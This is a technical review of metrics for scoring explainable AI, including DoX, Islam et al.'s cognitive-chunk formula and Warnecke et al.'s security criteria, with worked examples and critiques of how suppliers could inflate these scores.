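For explainability, the working group does describe a measurement. An assessor should estimate how explainable a piece of information is from "its relevance to answering a (pre-defined) set of archetypal questions". The entry doesn't list the questions or give a formula or pass mark. The working group took its description almost word for word from the source in its footnote, *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021). That paper presents the Degree of Explainability (DoX), a metric Sovrano and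 Vitali developed at the University of Bologna.

### Explaining as answering questions

DoX comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory of explanation. Achinstein thought that explaining was an "illocutionary act", which is something a speaker does by speaking, such as promising or warning. On his view, a speaker explains by answering a question with the intention of making someone understand, so filling in the blanks of a standard reply is not explaining.

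A program cannot easily check anyone's intentions, so *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), an earlier paper behind the metric, replaces intention with something a program can look for. It treats explaining as answering both the question someone asked and the unspoken questions that their background and goals raise. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) describes this as trying to anticipate mostly unknown needs. If an operator asks what the drone has found, "a launcher" is an answer but not an explanation. "A launcher, because there is a raised tube on the roof" also answers the unspoken "why?"

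Archetypal questions are generic questions that people can ask about almost anything. Sovrano and Vitali use 25 of them, taken from linguistic theories of how sentences and longer passages convey meaning. Eight are single words: what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why. The other seventeen are longer, such as "what is the reason", "in what case" and "unless what". The list does not include "what if", a common question in research on explainable AI, although "in what case" is close in meaning.

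### How the score works

To calculate DoX, an assessor needs a text and a list of the things it is supposed to explain, called aspects. The program breaks the text into small units of information, called details, and removes duplicates. It then combines each archetypal question q with each aspect a to make a specific question qₐ, such as "why a launcher?". A language model trained to match answers with questions scores how relevant each detail d is to that question. This score is the pertinence, p(d, qₐ).

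The rest is addition and averaging:

P(a, q) = the sum of p(d, qₐ) over the details about aspect a, leaving out scores below a threshold t

R(q) = the sum of P(a, q) over all aspects ÷ the number of aspects

average DoX = the sum of R(q) over all questions ÷ the number of questions

P, the cumulative pertinence, estimates how much content in the text answers one question about one aspect. An aspect's explanatory illocution is its set of P values, one per question. The set of R values is the DoX, and the average DoX reduces it to a single number so that assessors can compare texts. Sovrano and Vitali set the threshold at 0.15 because it worked well on their two test systems.

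Suppose the drone operator's screen shows this text: "Launcher, because there is a raised tube on the roof. The tube has been in view for nine seconds." The aspects are "launcher" and "tube". For brevity, the example uses only three questions and treats each sentence as one detail. The first sentence is about both aspects, and the second is only about the tube. The scores below are invented.

| Question | Launcher, sentence 1 | Tube, sentence 1 | Tube, sentence 2 | R, the average over both aspects |
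|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 (left out) | 0.45 |
| How | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| When | 0.10 (left out) | 0.05 (left out) | 0.70 | 0.35 |

For "how", the two tube scores add up to 0.40 and the launcher also has 0.40, so the average over the two aspects is 0.40. The average DoX is (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.35) ÷ 3 = 0.40.

In Sovrano and Vitali's example about heart disease, a sentence saying that angina happens when part of the heart lacks oxygen has an average DoX of 0.29. It scores between 0.57 and 0.59 on questions about causes, such as "why" and "how", and zero on most of the others, including "who". A sentence about having an article accepted by a journal scores zero on every question because it has nothing to do with the heart. The metric can therefore at least distinguish a relevant text from an irrelevant one.

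### The experiments

Sovrano and Vitali tested DoX on two systems. One is an IBM demonstration that uses a neural network to decide whether to approve a loan, and an explanation method called CEM to identify what the applicant would have to change to get a different decision. The other predicts a patient's risk of heart disease and uses TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, to show how much each measurement contributed. The heart disease system is intended for help-desk staff who decide whether a caller should speak to a doctor.

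The first experiment compared the text on each system's screen with and without the output of the explanation method. Sovrano and Vitali expected the text with that output to score higher, and it did on both systems. They repeated the calculation with two language models, MiniLM and the Universal Sentence Encoder.

For the second experiment, Sovrano and Vitali used two earlier studies in which people took multiple-choice quizzes about the systems. Some participants saw only the normal screen, which included explanations. Others could also consult a set of web pages, 58 for the loan system and 103 for the heart system. Sovrano and Vitali took a new list of aspects from the quiz questions and calculated DoX for both conditions.

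| Experiment | System and text | Average DoX, MiniLM | Average DoX, Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan system, without CEM | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 1 | Loan system, with CEM | 1.52 | 0.86 |
| 1 | Heart system, without TreeSHAP | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1 | Heart system, with TreeSHAP | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| 2 | Loan system, normal screen | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| 2 | Loan system, with web pages | 18.75 | 12.86 |
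| 2 | Heart system, normal screen | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Heart system, with web pages | 21.59 | 17.55 |

The loan study had 103 participants, recruited online. Of these, 51 used the normal screen and 52 used an interactive version that let them click on terms to read more. The interactive group did better on the five of seven quiz questions that could not be answered from the normal screen. Sovrano and Vitali tested this difference with a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by ranking all their scores together (U = 849.5, p = 0.007).

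The heart study had 89 participants, all university students, with about 20 for each version of the system. The normal screen could not answer 15 of the 18 questions, and on those 15, all three versions that used the web pages beat it. The advantage was clearest for an interactive version that also let users type their own questions (U = 40, p = 0.0002) and weakest for a version that organised the material only around "why" and "how" (U = 65.5, p = 0.02).

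The third version was a plain document of more than 50 printed pages with a table of contents (U = 48, p = 0.003). This comparison is the most useful because the document was not interactive, so its advantage must have come mainly from the extra information, which DoX is meant to measure.

Sovrano and Vitali conclude that DoX can serve as a proxy for explainability, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The statistical tests cover only questions whose answers were not on the normal screen, so the participants who did better were those who had been given the answers. The studies also compare a single screen with dozens of web pages. They do not show whether a text that scores 1.5 helps people more than one that scores 1.2, which a buyer choosing between two similar products would need to know.

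Many of the quiz questions were about heart disease rather than the AI. Participants had to say, for example, what LDL cholesterol is or which type of heart disease is most common in the United States. The web pages helped them learn about heart disease, which is useful for help-desk staff, but a person can learn a lot about it without finding out why the model gave a particular patient a high risk score.

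### A false explanation can score just as well

In the annex, the European Defence Agency's working group defines explainability partly as the ability to explain how a system's output is determined. DoX cannot show whether an explanation does this correctly. Suppose the drone's system labelled the vehicle a launcher because of wide wheel tracks in the mud, and the tube had no influence. If an evaluator painted the tube out of the image, the label would stay the same. The text on the screen would still score 0.40, because the calculation uses only the text.

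Sovrano and Vitali define DoX on the assumption that the information is correct, and write that assessors should always combine it with other metrics that can evaluate correctness. This is reasonable, but the annex leaves out both the assumption and the advice. An assessor who followed its entry alone could give a high score to a false explanation because it was fluent and relevant.

A supplier could also raise the score by adding text. Suppose the supplier adds this sentence from a recognition manual to the screen: "Launchers raise their tubes when they are about to fire." If the sentence scores 0.60 on "when" for each aspect and falls below the threshold on the other questions, R for "when" rises from 0.35 to 0.95. The average DoX rises from 0.40 to 0.60, although the new sentence does not explain why the system flagged this vehicle.

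This follows from using a sum for cumulative pertinence. Sovrano and Vitali argue that a mean would make it impossible to compare a small body of information with a larger one. They accept that, with a sum, the scores cannot be scaled from 0 to 1, because nobody can know the largest possible number of details. Giving more credit for more information makes sense for a reference library but usually not for an operator's screen, and DoX, like comprehensiveness, has no penalty for length.

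### The choices behind the number

DoX is objective in the sense that two assessors who run the same program on the same text get the same result. The program is public, and the calculation costs much less than a study with people. But someone has to choose the settings first, and these choices can change which explanation scores higher.

The list of questions is one such choice. Suppose a rival supplier's text has R values of 0.60 for "why", 0.30 for "how" and zero for "when". Its average is 0.30, below the original text's 0.40. If the buyer removes "when" from the list, the rival's average rises to 0.45, above the original's new average of 0.425. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that equal weights may be wrong, since researchers seem to agree that "why" is the most important question in explainable AI. They still weight the questions equally because they think any ranking is prone to subjectivity.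 But equal weighting is also a judgement, and for an operator deciding whether to fire, "why" surely deserves more weight than "whose".

The list of aspects can matter even more. With MiniLM, the heart system's normal screen scored 1.49 in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second, mainly because Sovrano and Vitali had changed what the screen was supposed to explain. A DoX score is therefore almost meaningless without its list of aspects. In a contract, the buyer could write the list to specify what the operator needs to understand.

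The language model affects both the size of the scores and the ranking of the questions. For the heart system with TreeSHAP, "why" ranked first among the eight single-word questions with MiniLM but seventh with the Universal Sentence Encoder. A supplier asked to show that its explanations were especially good at answering "why" could pass or fail depending on which model the assessor used.

The scores for the different questions are also suspiciously close together. With MiniLM, the same screen, a list of a patient's risk factors, scored 1.63 for "why" and 1.38 for "where", although it contains little about where anything is. This suggests that the scores depend much more on the topic and the amount of text than on whether the text answers the question.

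Sovrano and Vitali reply that DoX rose as expected in every comparison with both language models. They suggest that assessors might use several standardised models for a thorough estimate. The smallest increase they report is nearly threefold, so their results support using DoX to detect large differences but give less reason to trust it for small ones. The software version also matters, as some previously published scores changed after improvements to the program, including the removal of duplicate details.

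DoX is also difficult to apply to target recognition, because it works only on text and explanations of image models are often heat maps that highlight parts of the picture. Somebody has to describe the heat map in words before the program can score it. Sovrano and Vitali had to convert images into text for their first experiment. A supplier who wrote the descriptions could improve the score by rewording them, without changing the explanation method.

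### Where the measure could still be useful

DoX seems better suited to manuals and training material than to individual alerts. Sovrano and Vitali think it is most useful for large collections of explanatory information. A ministry could list what operators must understand about a system, such as its sensors, known weaknesses and the meaning of its confidence figures, and use DoX to find topics that the supplier's documents barely cover. An assessor could do this without access to the model, which helps when the model is classified. People would still have to check that the documents were accurate.

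To use DoX as a requirement, the buyer would have to specify the aspects, the questions, the language model, the software version, the pertinence threshold and a pass mark. Sovrano and Vitali leave the choice of a reasonable pass mark to future work. They also say that DoX cannot fully replace user studies, because systems with the same score can differ in how well people use them. In the heart study, all three versions drew on the same web pages and had the same DoX, but users of the version limited to "why" and "how" could not reach the answer to one of the quiz questions.

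### What the working group wants next

The European Defence Agency's working group found that most standards for trustworthy AI apply across all sectors, and that most of the work so far covers only supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Armed forces also need standards for other kinds of AI, such as systems that learn by trial and error. Civil standards neglect some military constraints, such as scarce training data and the need to reapprove systems after frequent upgrades. The group does not claim to have produced a finished standard.

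The working group's recommendations include a plan for managing defence AI standards, a framework for managing AI risks, requirements for test facilities, and a standardised framework for end-to-end evaluation of what it calls "generative-purpose" AI in defence. The white paper is expected to feed into version 2.0 of the agency's action plan on AI, where the working group could make the list of properties more precise. For explainability, the most urgent change would be to restore the condition the annex left out, by requiring a separate test of whether the explanation is true of the model.

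## Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor's formula for scoring explainability

In *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019) proposed a score that, unlike DoX, falls when someone adds text to an explanation. The three computer scientists, then at Tennessee Technological University, assumed that an explanation is better when its reader has fewer pieces of information to relate to each other. They had already built a mortgage model whose predictions they considered easier to explain than usual, and they devised the formula to try to measure how much easier.

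### From seven items to a formula

Islam and colleagues define explainability as "the extent of transferable qualitative understanding of the relationship between model input and prediction". The explanation should also suit its recipient. They chose the word "qualitative" because people usually want a selection of causes. An engineer debugging a model may need every cause, but Islam and colleagues treat that as a separate problem.

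Islam and colleagues measure the pieces of information in an explanation in "cognitive chunks", a unit that comes from psychology. In 1956 George Miller argued that people can handle seven items at a time, plus or minus two. An item can be a group that someone has learned to treat as one thing, which psychologists call a chunk. For example, someone who has heard of the FBI can treat the letters F, B and I as one item instead of three. In Islam and colleagues' experiment, each feature counts as one chunk.

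They build the formula in four steps:

E = 1/Nc

E = 1/Nc + (1 − I)

E = 1/Ni + 1/No + (1 − I)

E = w₁/Ni + w₂/No + w₃(1 − I)

E is explainability and Nc is the number of chunks, so at the first step one chunk scores 1 and ten chunks score 0.1. The second step adds a term for interaction, I, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the effects of the chunks on the prediction are hard to separate. The third step replaces Nc with Ni, the number of chunks that go into the model, and No, the number in the explanation. The last step gives each term a weight, one third by default. The weights add up to 1, which keeps E between 0 and 1. E reaches 1 only with one input chunk, one output chunk and no interaction.

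The formula can score a model as a whole or a single decision. For a single decision, Ni stays the same, while No and I depend on which features the explanation mentions.

### What interaction means and how they measured it

The toy intrusion detector has no interaction, because failed logins add 0.5 to the score whatever the port or the hour. If they added 0.5 by day and 0.9 at night, their contribution would depend on the time. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that LIME and Shapley values give only additive explanations, which do not separate interactions from the effects of single features. An analyst reading a list of attributions would therefore not see that the logins mattered more because it was night, which is a good reason to include interaction in a score.

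Islam and colleagues sometimes describe interaction as correlation between features, but the two are different. If intruders prefer to guess passwords at night, for example, failed logins and night-time traffic would rise together in the data. The toy detector would still add them separately, so its interaction would still be zero.

They measured I with iml, a package for the programming language R. According to the documentation page *Interaction function*, the package splits the model's prediction into a part that depends only on one feature and a part that depends only on the others. If the two parts add up to the full prediction, the feature does not interact with the others. Any variation in the prediction that the two parts don't account for is the feature's interaction strength.

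This produces one number per feature, but the formula needs one number for the model. Islam and colleagues do not explain how they combined the feature numbers. An average and a maximum could give very different values of I. Another R package, hstats, has a separate statistic for the whole model. Islam and colleagues also trained several types of model without saying which one their values of I describe. The values can vary even with the same program and data, because results usually differ between runs when the program works from a sample of the data, as Islam and colleagues warn in their 2021 survey.

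### The mortgage experiment

The only experiment concerns mortgage default, which the researchers also call bankruptcy. It uses data from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac, described in *Infusing domain knowledge in AI-based "black box" models for better explainability* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2019). The sample has 113,130 records, of which 198 are defaults. The researchers kept 30 of the original 54 features and dropped the rest, which looked unimportant.

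They then looked for features that specialists already use. They collected the variables from 33 papers on predicting mortgage default, found recurring combinations, and matched them to the "five Cs" that lenders traditionally consider: character, capital, capacity, collateral and cycle (the state of the economy).

The formula paper compares three versions of the model's inputs. The first has all 30 features, and the second has seven that match the five Cs. For the third, the researchers combined those seven into five new features, one for each C, by multiplying the related features by their correlation coefficients and adding the results. The table gives scores recalculated with weights of exactly one third.

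| Version | Input chunks, Ni | Output chunks, No | Interaction, I | E, recalculated | E, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 30 | 30 | 0.556 | 0.1702 | 0.1701 |
| Domain features | 7 | 7 | 0.5233 | 0.2541 | 0.2539 |
| Constructed features | 7 | 5 | 0.5251 | 0.2726 | 0.2723 |

The published scores are slightly lower, but match exactly if the weights are rounded to 0.333. Islam and colleagues report that the constructed features improve explainability by 60.14% over the original ones, and the arithmetic supports that figure.

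The 60% improvement amounts to 0.102 points. Cutting the inputs from 30 to seven contributes 0.037, cutting the outputs from 30 to five contributes 0.056, and lower interaction contributes 0.010. Nine-tenths of the gain therefore comes from the numbers of inputs and outputs, which the researchers chose themselves and could have written down before training a model.

No people took part, so the experiment cannot show whether a loan officer understands a prediction better when "capacity" replaces several familiar figures. Islam and colleagues also say that the shorter lists barely reduced the models' performance. If they tested on 30% of the records, as in the earlier mortgage paper, the test set had only about 59 defaults. Each missed default would then lower a model's detection rate by 1.7 percentage points, so small differences in performance would be hard to interpret.

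### A short false explanation scores well

Islam and colleagues claim that SHAP could not raise the original model's score above 0.17 because it does not reduce the number of output chunks, but this is true only if the screen shows all 30 SHAP values. If a designer showed only the five largest and I stayed at 0.556, the score would rise to (1/30 + 1/5 + 0.444) ÷ 3 = 0.226. That increase is more than half of what the researchers gained by redesigning the inputs. Whether the five values summarise the prediction fairly depends on how much the other 25 features contributed to it, and the formula has no term for that.

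The designer could go further and show only one feature, chosen from the 24 that the researchers had dropped. The model never receives that feature, so the explanation is false, but it scores (1/30 + 1 + 0.444) ÷ 3 = 0.49, or 1.8 times the best score in the table. An assessor might set I to zero, since a single chunk has nothing to interact with, and the score would rise to 0.68.

Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor list fidelity, accuracy and stability among the properties of explanations. They recommend that explanations be as truthful as possible, although they put selectiveness first. But their formula covers only part of what makes an explanation comprehensible, and none of the other properties.

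DoX has the same gap, but suppliers would exploit it by adding sentences rather than removing features. A buyer who used both scores would make each trick harder, but a false explanation of moderate length could still score reasonably well on both.

### The weights and the number seven

Islam and colleagues suggest that healthcare or finance might need different weights, but they give no method for choosing them. The original features do worst on every term, so they come last whatever the weights. However, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the weights. The constructed features are 14% better than the original ones if interaction has a weight of 0.8 and each count has 0.1, but 101% better if interaction has 0.2 and each count has 0.4.

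Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking. With equal weights, the five-feature SHAP display scores 0.226, lower than the 0.254 for a full list from the seven-feature model. If the output count has a weight of 0.8 and the other terms have 0.1 each, the SHAP display scores higher, at 0.208 against 0.176. An army whose operators have only seconds to read might choose those weights in good faith, but a supplier might also choose them to favour its own product, so the buyer would have to fix the weights before seeing any bids.

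The formula does not include Miller's figure of seven. Cutting an explanation from 30 chunks to seven raises E by 0.037, and cutting it from seven to one raises E by 0.286, almost eight times as much. If people can handle about seven items, the cut from 30 to seven should usually help them more.

Seven may also be too high. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit on working memory is closer to four chunks, which is fewer than the five Cs. Adopting his figure would not change any score, because the formula has no threshold. It is unclear how far either limit applies to a display, since an analyst can look back at the screen instead of holding everything in memory.

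Deciding what counts as one chunk is a bigger difficulty. Doshi-Velez and Kim had used the term "cognitive chunks" two years earlier for the basic units of an explanation. They asked what form the chunks take as well as how many there are, since a typical example can contain far more information than a single feature. In the experiment in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a chunk was a newly introduced concept. In one set of tasks, each extra chunk slowed readers about six times as much as an extra term did, and in another, nearly three times as much. A reader may therefore find "capacity", which has to be learned, much harder than "credit score".

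Even the published table depends on such a choice. The third model uses five constructed features, but the researchers counted the seven features used to construct them as its inputs. Counting five would raise its score from 0.273 to 0.292.

*Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) takes more account of the reader. It breaks an algorithm into steps and gives each one a difficulty score that grows exponentially with the number of elements someone has to consider together. The total depends on the group of users, because prior knowledge makes some steps easier. Islam and colleagues' definition emphasises the recipient, so this method fits it better than their own formula does. However, an assessor would need to know what each group of users already understands.

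### The same approach in intrusion detection

Islam, Eberle, Ghafoor and two colleagues (2019) also applied their method of building simpler features to computer security, in *Domain Knowledge Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Intrusion Detection and Response*. They used CICIDS2017, a collection of network traffic that includes password guessing, port scans and attempts to overload a server. They replaced the five Cs with three traditional goals of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

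Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor first decided which security goals each type of attack threatens. Overloading a server threatens availability and scanning its ports threatens confidentiality, while botnets and attacks on websites threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. They then took the three features that best identify each attack, which reduced 78 features to 22, and labelled each feature with the goals its attack threatens. Average packet size, for example, helps to identify distributed denial-of-service attacks, so it became an availability feature.

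They then combined the 22 features into three totals, one for each goal. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, then added it if it rises with the target the model predicts and subtracted it if it falls as the target rises. If a feature belonged to several goals, they split its value between them. They report that a model using the three totals performs almost as well as before and handles unknown attacks better.

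If interaction stayed the same and the 22 features counted as inputs, going from 78 chunks on each side to 22 inputs and three outputs would raise the formula's score, E, by 0.118, more than the total gain in the mortgage experiment. The benefit to an analyst is less clear. A high availability total indicates what is at risk, but not which connections to examine, and a botnet could raise all three totals at once. A commander deciding whether to disconnect a network might find the totals more useful than packet statistics.

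The method has an advantage over LIME, which only approximates the model, because here the three totals are the model's inputs. Islam and colleagues emphasise this in the 2021 survey. The method solves only part of the problem, because a neural network or random forest can still combine three inputs in complicated ways, so someone still has to work out how much each total contributed to an alarm.

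### What the formula is good for

The formula takes little effort to use. Counting features takes minutes, and an assessor can estimate interaction (I) from a model's outputs without examining its internals, so the same calculation works for a decision tree and a neural network. Once a buyer has defined a chunk and fixed the method for estimating I, two assessors should get nearly the same score. Islam and colleagues present the formula as a proxy measure and name human studies as future work.

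Their survey two years later did not include that work. It describes the formula but does not test it further, and it still lists measuring human comprehension as an open challenge. A buyer could reasonably use the formula to compare several layouts of one explanation, once a separate test has shown that all of them are faithful. The formula gives much weaker grounds for choosing between two suppliers' systems, and none for setting a pass mark, because nobody has shown what a score of 0.27 means for a reader.

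### Scores that keep the parts separate

Islam and colleagues built on *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019), which proposes three measures of a model's complexity and does not add them up. The first is the number of features the model uses, counted by replacing each feature's value with other values from the data and checking whether any prediction changes. The second is the interaction between features, measured as the share of variation in the model's predictions that a sum of single-feature effects does not account for. The third is main effect complexity, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to describe each feature's effect as a series of straight lines.

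The 2019 formula has no equivalent of main effect complexity, which matters for some detectors. If very small and very large packets are both suspicious, the effect of packet size is U-shaped, and a single average weight might be close to zero even though the feature is important. The formula would give this detector the same score as one in which suspicion simply rises with size.

Molnar and colleagues also found evidence that interaction between features makes explanations less reliable. They trained three types of model on 500 simulated cases and plotted the average effect of a feature in each model. The more interaction a model had, the worse the average curve described individual cases.

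Keeping the measures separate lets a buyer see the trade-offs between them. Molnar and colleagues found 27 models for predicting the quality of white wine on a scale from 0 to 10, each with a different balance between error and the three measures. The most accurate was off by 0.41 points on average, used 11 features and had an interaction strength of 0.64. Another had no interaction but was off by 0.58. A decision tree used only four features and was off by 0.59, with an interaction strength of 0.2. If these figures went into Islam and colleagues' formula with equal weights, and every feature used also appeared in the explanation, the tree would score 0.43 and the model without interaction 0.39. Those two scores alone would not show the buyer that the tree uses fewer features while the other model has less interaction.

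Molnar and colleagues note that their measures can rate a short, easily read decision tree as complex because the measures ignore the model's structure. The overview *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), which includes these measures among possible goals for automated model design, adds that attempts to quantify interpretability focus mainly on tabular data. For drone footage, an assessor would first have to decide whether a chunk is a pixel, an edge or a vehicle.

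### Adding a test of the explanation's logic

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to checking whether an explanation is true. He proposes four metrics: D, the difference in performance between the model and the logic given as its explanation; R, the number of rules in the explanation; F, the number of features used to construct it; and S, its stability under slight resampling of the data. He worries that user studies can mislead when the explanation does not match the model, because people may be satisfied with a false one.

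For R and F, Rosenfeld subtracts a penalty from the system's performance:

penalty = λ × (size − c), or zero if the size is no greater than c

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule or feature, and c is the number that readers can manage easily. With λ at 0.005 and c at 1, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02. Rosenfeld suggests that c might be about seven, subject to further studies. With c at 7 and the same λ, the 30 mortgage features would lose 0.115, but an explanation with seven or five features would lose nothing. A supplier would then have no reason to cut a readable explanation down to one feature.

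D should expose an explanation that names only an irrelevant feature, because nobody could use that explanation to predict what the model will do. But the test could fail on the mortgage data if the assessor measured performance by accuracy. Only 198 of the 113,130 records are defaults, so a rule that always predicts "no default" is right 99.8% of the time, and D would be tiny.

Rosenfeld also treats a model and its explanation as equivalent if D is zero, but the two can still give different answers. If each is wrong about 50 alerts in 1,000, but about different ones, they disagree on 100 alerts and D is zero. A security agency would do better to count how often the explanation's logic gives the same answer as the model, and to report the result for attacks separately because attacks are often rare in network traffic, as defaults are among mortgages.

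## Six criteria for explanations in computer security

In computer security, an explanation has to work on inputs from people who may be trying to deceive both the system and the analyst using it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) was the fullest early attempt to write criteria for this setting. Two of its six criteria, descriptive accuracy and sparsity, are general. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues consider the other four (completeness, stability, efficiency and robustness) more important in security than in other uses of deep learning.

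They rebuilt four published security systems, all of them neural networks with four to six layers. Drebin+ detects Android malware from features such as the permissions an app requests. DAMD also detects Android malware, but from the app's raw bytecode, so a single app can have 520,000 features. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files using 135 features, such as the number of fonts. VulDeePecker finds vulnerabilities in snippets of C and C++ code. The rebuilt systems were right on 91% to 99% of the test data.

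The study compares six explanation methods. Three are white-box methods, which read the network's internal parameters: plain gradients (how sharply the output responds to each feature), Integrated Gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are black-box methods, which only query the network with altered copies of the input. LEMNA is the only one of the six made specifically for security.

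The methods often gave conflicting explanations. For one snippet containing a buffer overflow, Integrated Gradients highlighted the command that fills a block of memory. LIME highlighted the command that copies it, and marked the filling command as evidence against a vulnerability. An analyst looking for the bug would need to know which explanation to trust.

### Descriptive accuracy and sparsity

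Descriptive accuracy is Warnecke and colleagues' term for faithfulness, which they measure by deletion:

DAₖ = f(x with its k most relevant features removed)

Here f is the network's score for the class it originally predicted, and the explanation determines which k features are the most relevant. A better explanation makes the score fall faster as k grows, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

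In the toy intrusion detector, removing failed logins, then the unusual port, then night-time traffic lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The area under the curve of these scores, averaged over the three steps, is 0.40. An explanation that ranked the features in the opposite order would give scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and an area of 0.60.

Sparsity matters because an analyst can take in a whole image at once but not thousands of bytecode instructions. To measure it, Warnecke and colleagues scale the relevance values to between −1 and 1 and calculate the "mass around zero":

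MAZ(r) = ∫₋ᵣʳ h(x) dx

where h is the normalised histogram of the values. MAZ(r) is the share of features whose relevance is within r of zero. If an explanation marks most features as irrelevant, this share is high even for small r, so a larger area under the curve is better. For one malicious app, LRP gave only 14 features a relevance above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048.

However, a small share of an app's features can be a large number. If 0.1% of the features stand out in an app with 520,000 features, the analyst still has 520 to read. A contract would probably need to limit the number of features that stand out as well as their share.

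Warnecke and colleagues require a method to do well on both accuracy and sparsity, because an explanation that highlights a few meaningless features is sparse but inaccurate. Islam and colleagues' formula would give such an explanation a high score.

### Completeness, stability and efficiency

An explanation method is complete if it can produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input. If a method is incomplete, an attacker could look for inputs that it can't explain to the analyst. White-box methods are generally complete because they calculate relevance directly from the network. Black-box methods can fail if almost all the altered copies of an input get the same classification as the original, because the method then can't learn which features affect the classification. For example, SHAP's explanation of one harmless Android app consisted entirely of zeros.

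To estimate how often this happens, Warnecke and colleagues counted the inputs for which fewer than 5% of the altered copies changed class. These made up 66% of the inputs for Drebin+, 45% for DAMD, 14% for Mimicus+ and 7% for VulDeePecker. The average is 33%, although the appendix that reports these figures also gives it as 29%.

Most of the failures involved harmless files. Removing a few suspicious features can make malware look harmless, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. This could also affect investigations. A detector that misses malware has classified it as harmless, so an investigator may get no explanation of why it was missed.

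Stability here means that repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation. The measure is the overlap between the top features of two runs:

IS(i, j) = |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k

Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the sets of the k most relevant features in runs i and j. The researchers used the top 10 features, or the top 50 for DAMD, and averaged the overlap over three runs. White-box methods scored the maximum of 1.0 because they don't use random sampling. No black-box method reached 0.5 on any system. On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared an average of only two of their top 50 features, so two analysts examining the same app could start from almost entirely different evidence.

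Efficiency means producing explanations "without delaying the typical workflow of an expert". LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest DAMD app. Efficiency can conflict with stability. LIME used only 500 altered copies per input, and using more would probably make its explanations more stable but slower to produce. A buyer should therefore test efficiency and stability with the same settings, because a supplier could otherwise use a slow configuration for the stability test and a fast one for the efficiency test.

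The table gives averages over the four systems. Times are for an ordinary processor.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Complete | Stability | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | No | 0.353 | 0.21 |
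| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | No | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | No | 0.279 | 4.8 |

The published summary gives 0.05 seconds for LRP, but that is the sum of its four times, not their average. The times for the black-box methods are too low because they exclude the time spent creating and classifying the altered copies.

### Why Integrated Gradients and LRP came first

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP because both gave accurate and sparse explanations, worked on every input and gave the same answer each time. They attribute the advantage to direct access to the network's parameters. Access alone is not enough, because plain gradients also have it and were much less accurate on DAMD and VulDeePecker.

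The claim that white-box methods did better on every criterion is too strong. LIME had slightly better average accuracy than plain gradients, and it narrowly beat Integrated Gradients on VulDeePecker (0.571 against 0.574). The text also gives run times under 50 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients and LRP, but Integrated Gradients averaged 300 milliseconds.

An outside assessor may not have access to the parameters of a classified or proprietary system. The researchers suggest either using LIME or training a substitute network on the original's outputs and explaining the substitute. With LRP, the substitutes shared about seven of the original's top ten features for Drebin+, but only five or six for Mimicus+. An assessor could use a substitute's explanations to look for obvious problems, but they are weak evidence about why the original system flagged a particular file.

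The study supplies most of a verifiable standard. It names properties, measures and test procedures, and its code and data are public, so others can repeat the tests. But it sets no pass marks. Stability requires an overlap close to 1, but no exact threshold is given, and the limit for efficiency depends on what would delay an expert in a given job.

### Robustness against manipulation

An explanation method is robust if an adversary cannot make its explanations differ from the actual basis for the model's predictions. Warnecke and colleagues gave all six methods the lowest rating for robustness, based on a review of published attacks rather than their own tests.

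*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes two aims of such attacks: changing the explanation while the prediction stays the same, and changing the prediction while the explanation stays similar. In the first case, an analyst might dismiss a correct alarm because the reasons shown look harmless. In the second, the analyst might accept a wrong verdict because the explanation looks familiar.

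These attacks are harder to carry out in security than in image recognition. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the attacker needs access to parts of the target system, and that altering a program may break it. They conclude that the size of the threat is difficult to judge.

Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, did test an adapted attack on Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, a white-box method that compares the network's response to an input with its response to a reference input. The explanations often ranked an irrelevant feature among the top three. The three methods still held up better than SHAP and LIME had in their earlier work, but the original attack was designed for SHAP and LIME, so the result is weak evidence of how white-box methods would withstand attacks aimed at them. Arreche and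 Abdallah advise against using any of the three in a live system yet, partly because an attacker could in theory replace the explanation an analyst sees.

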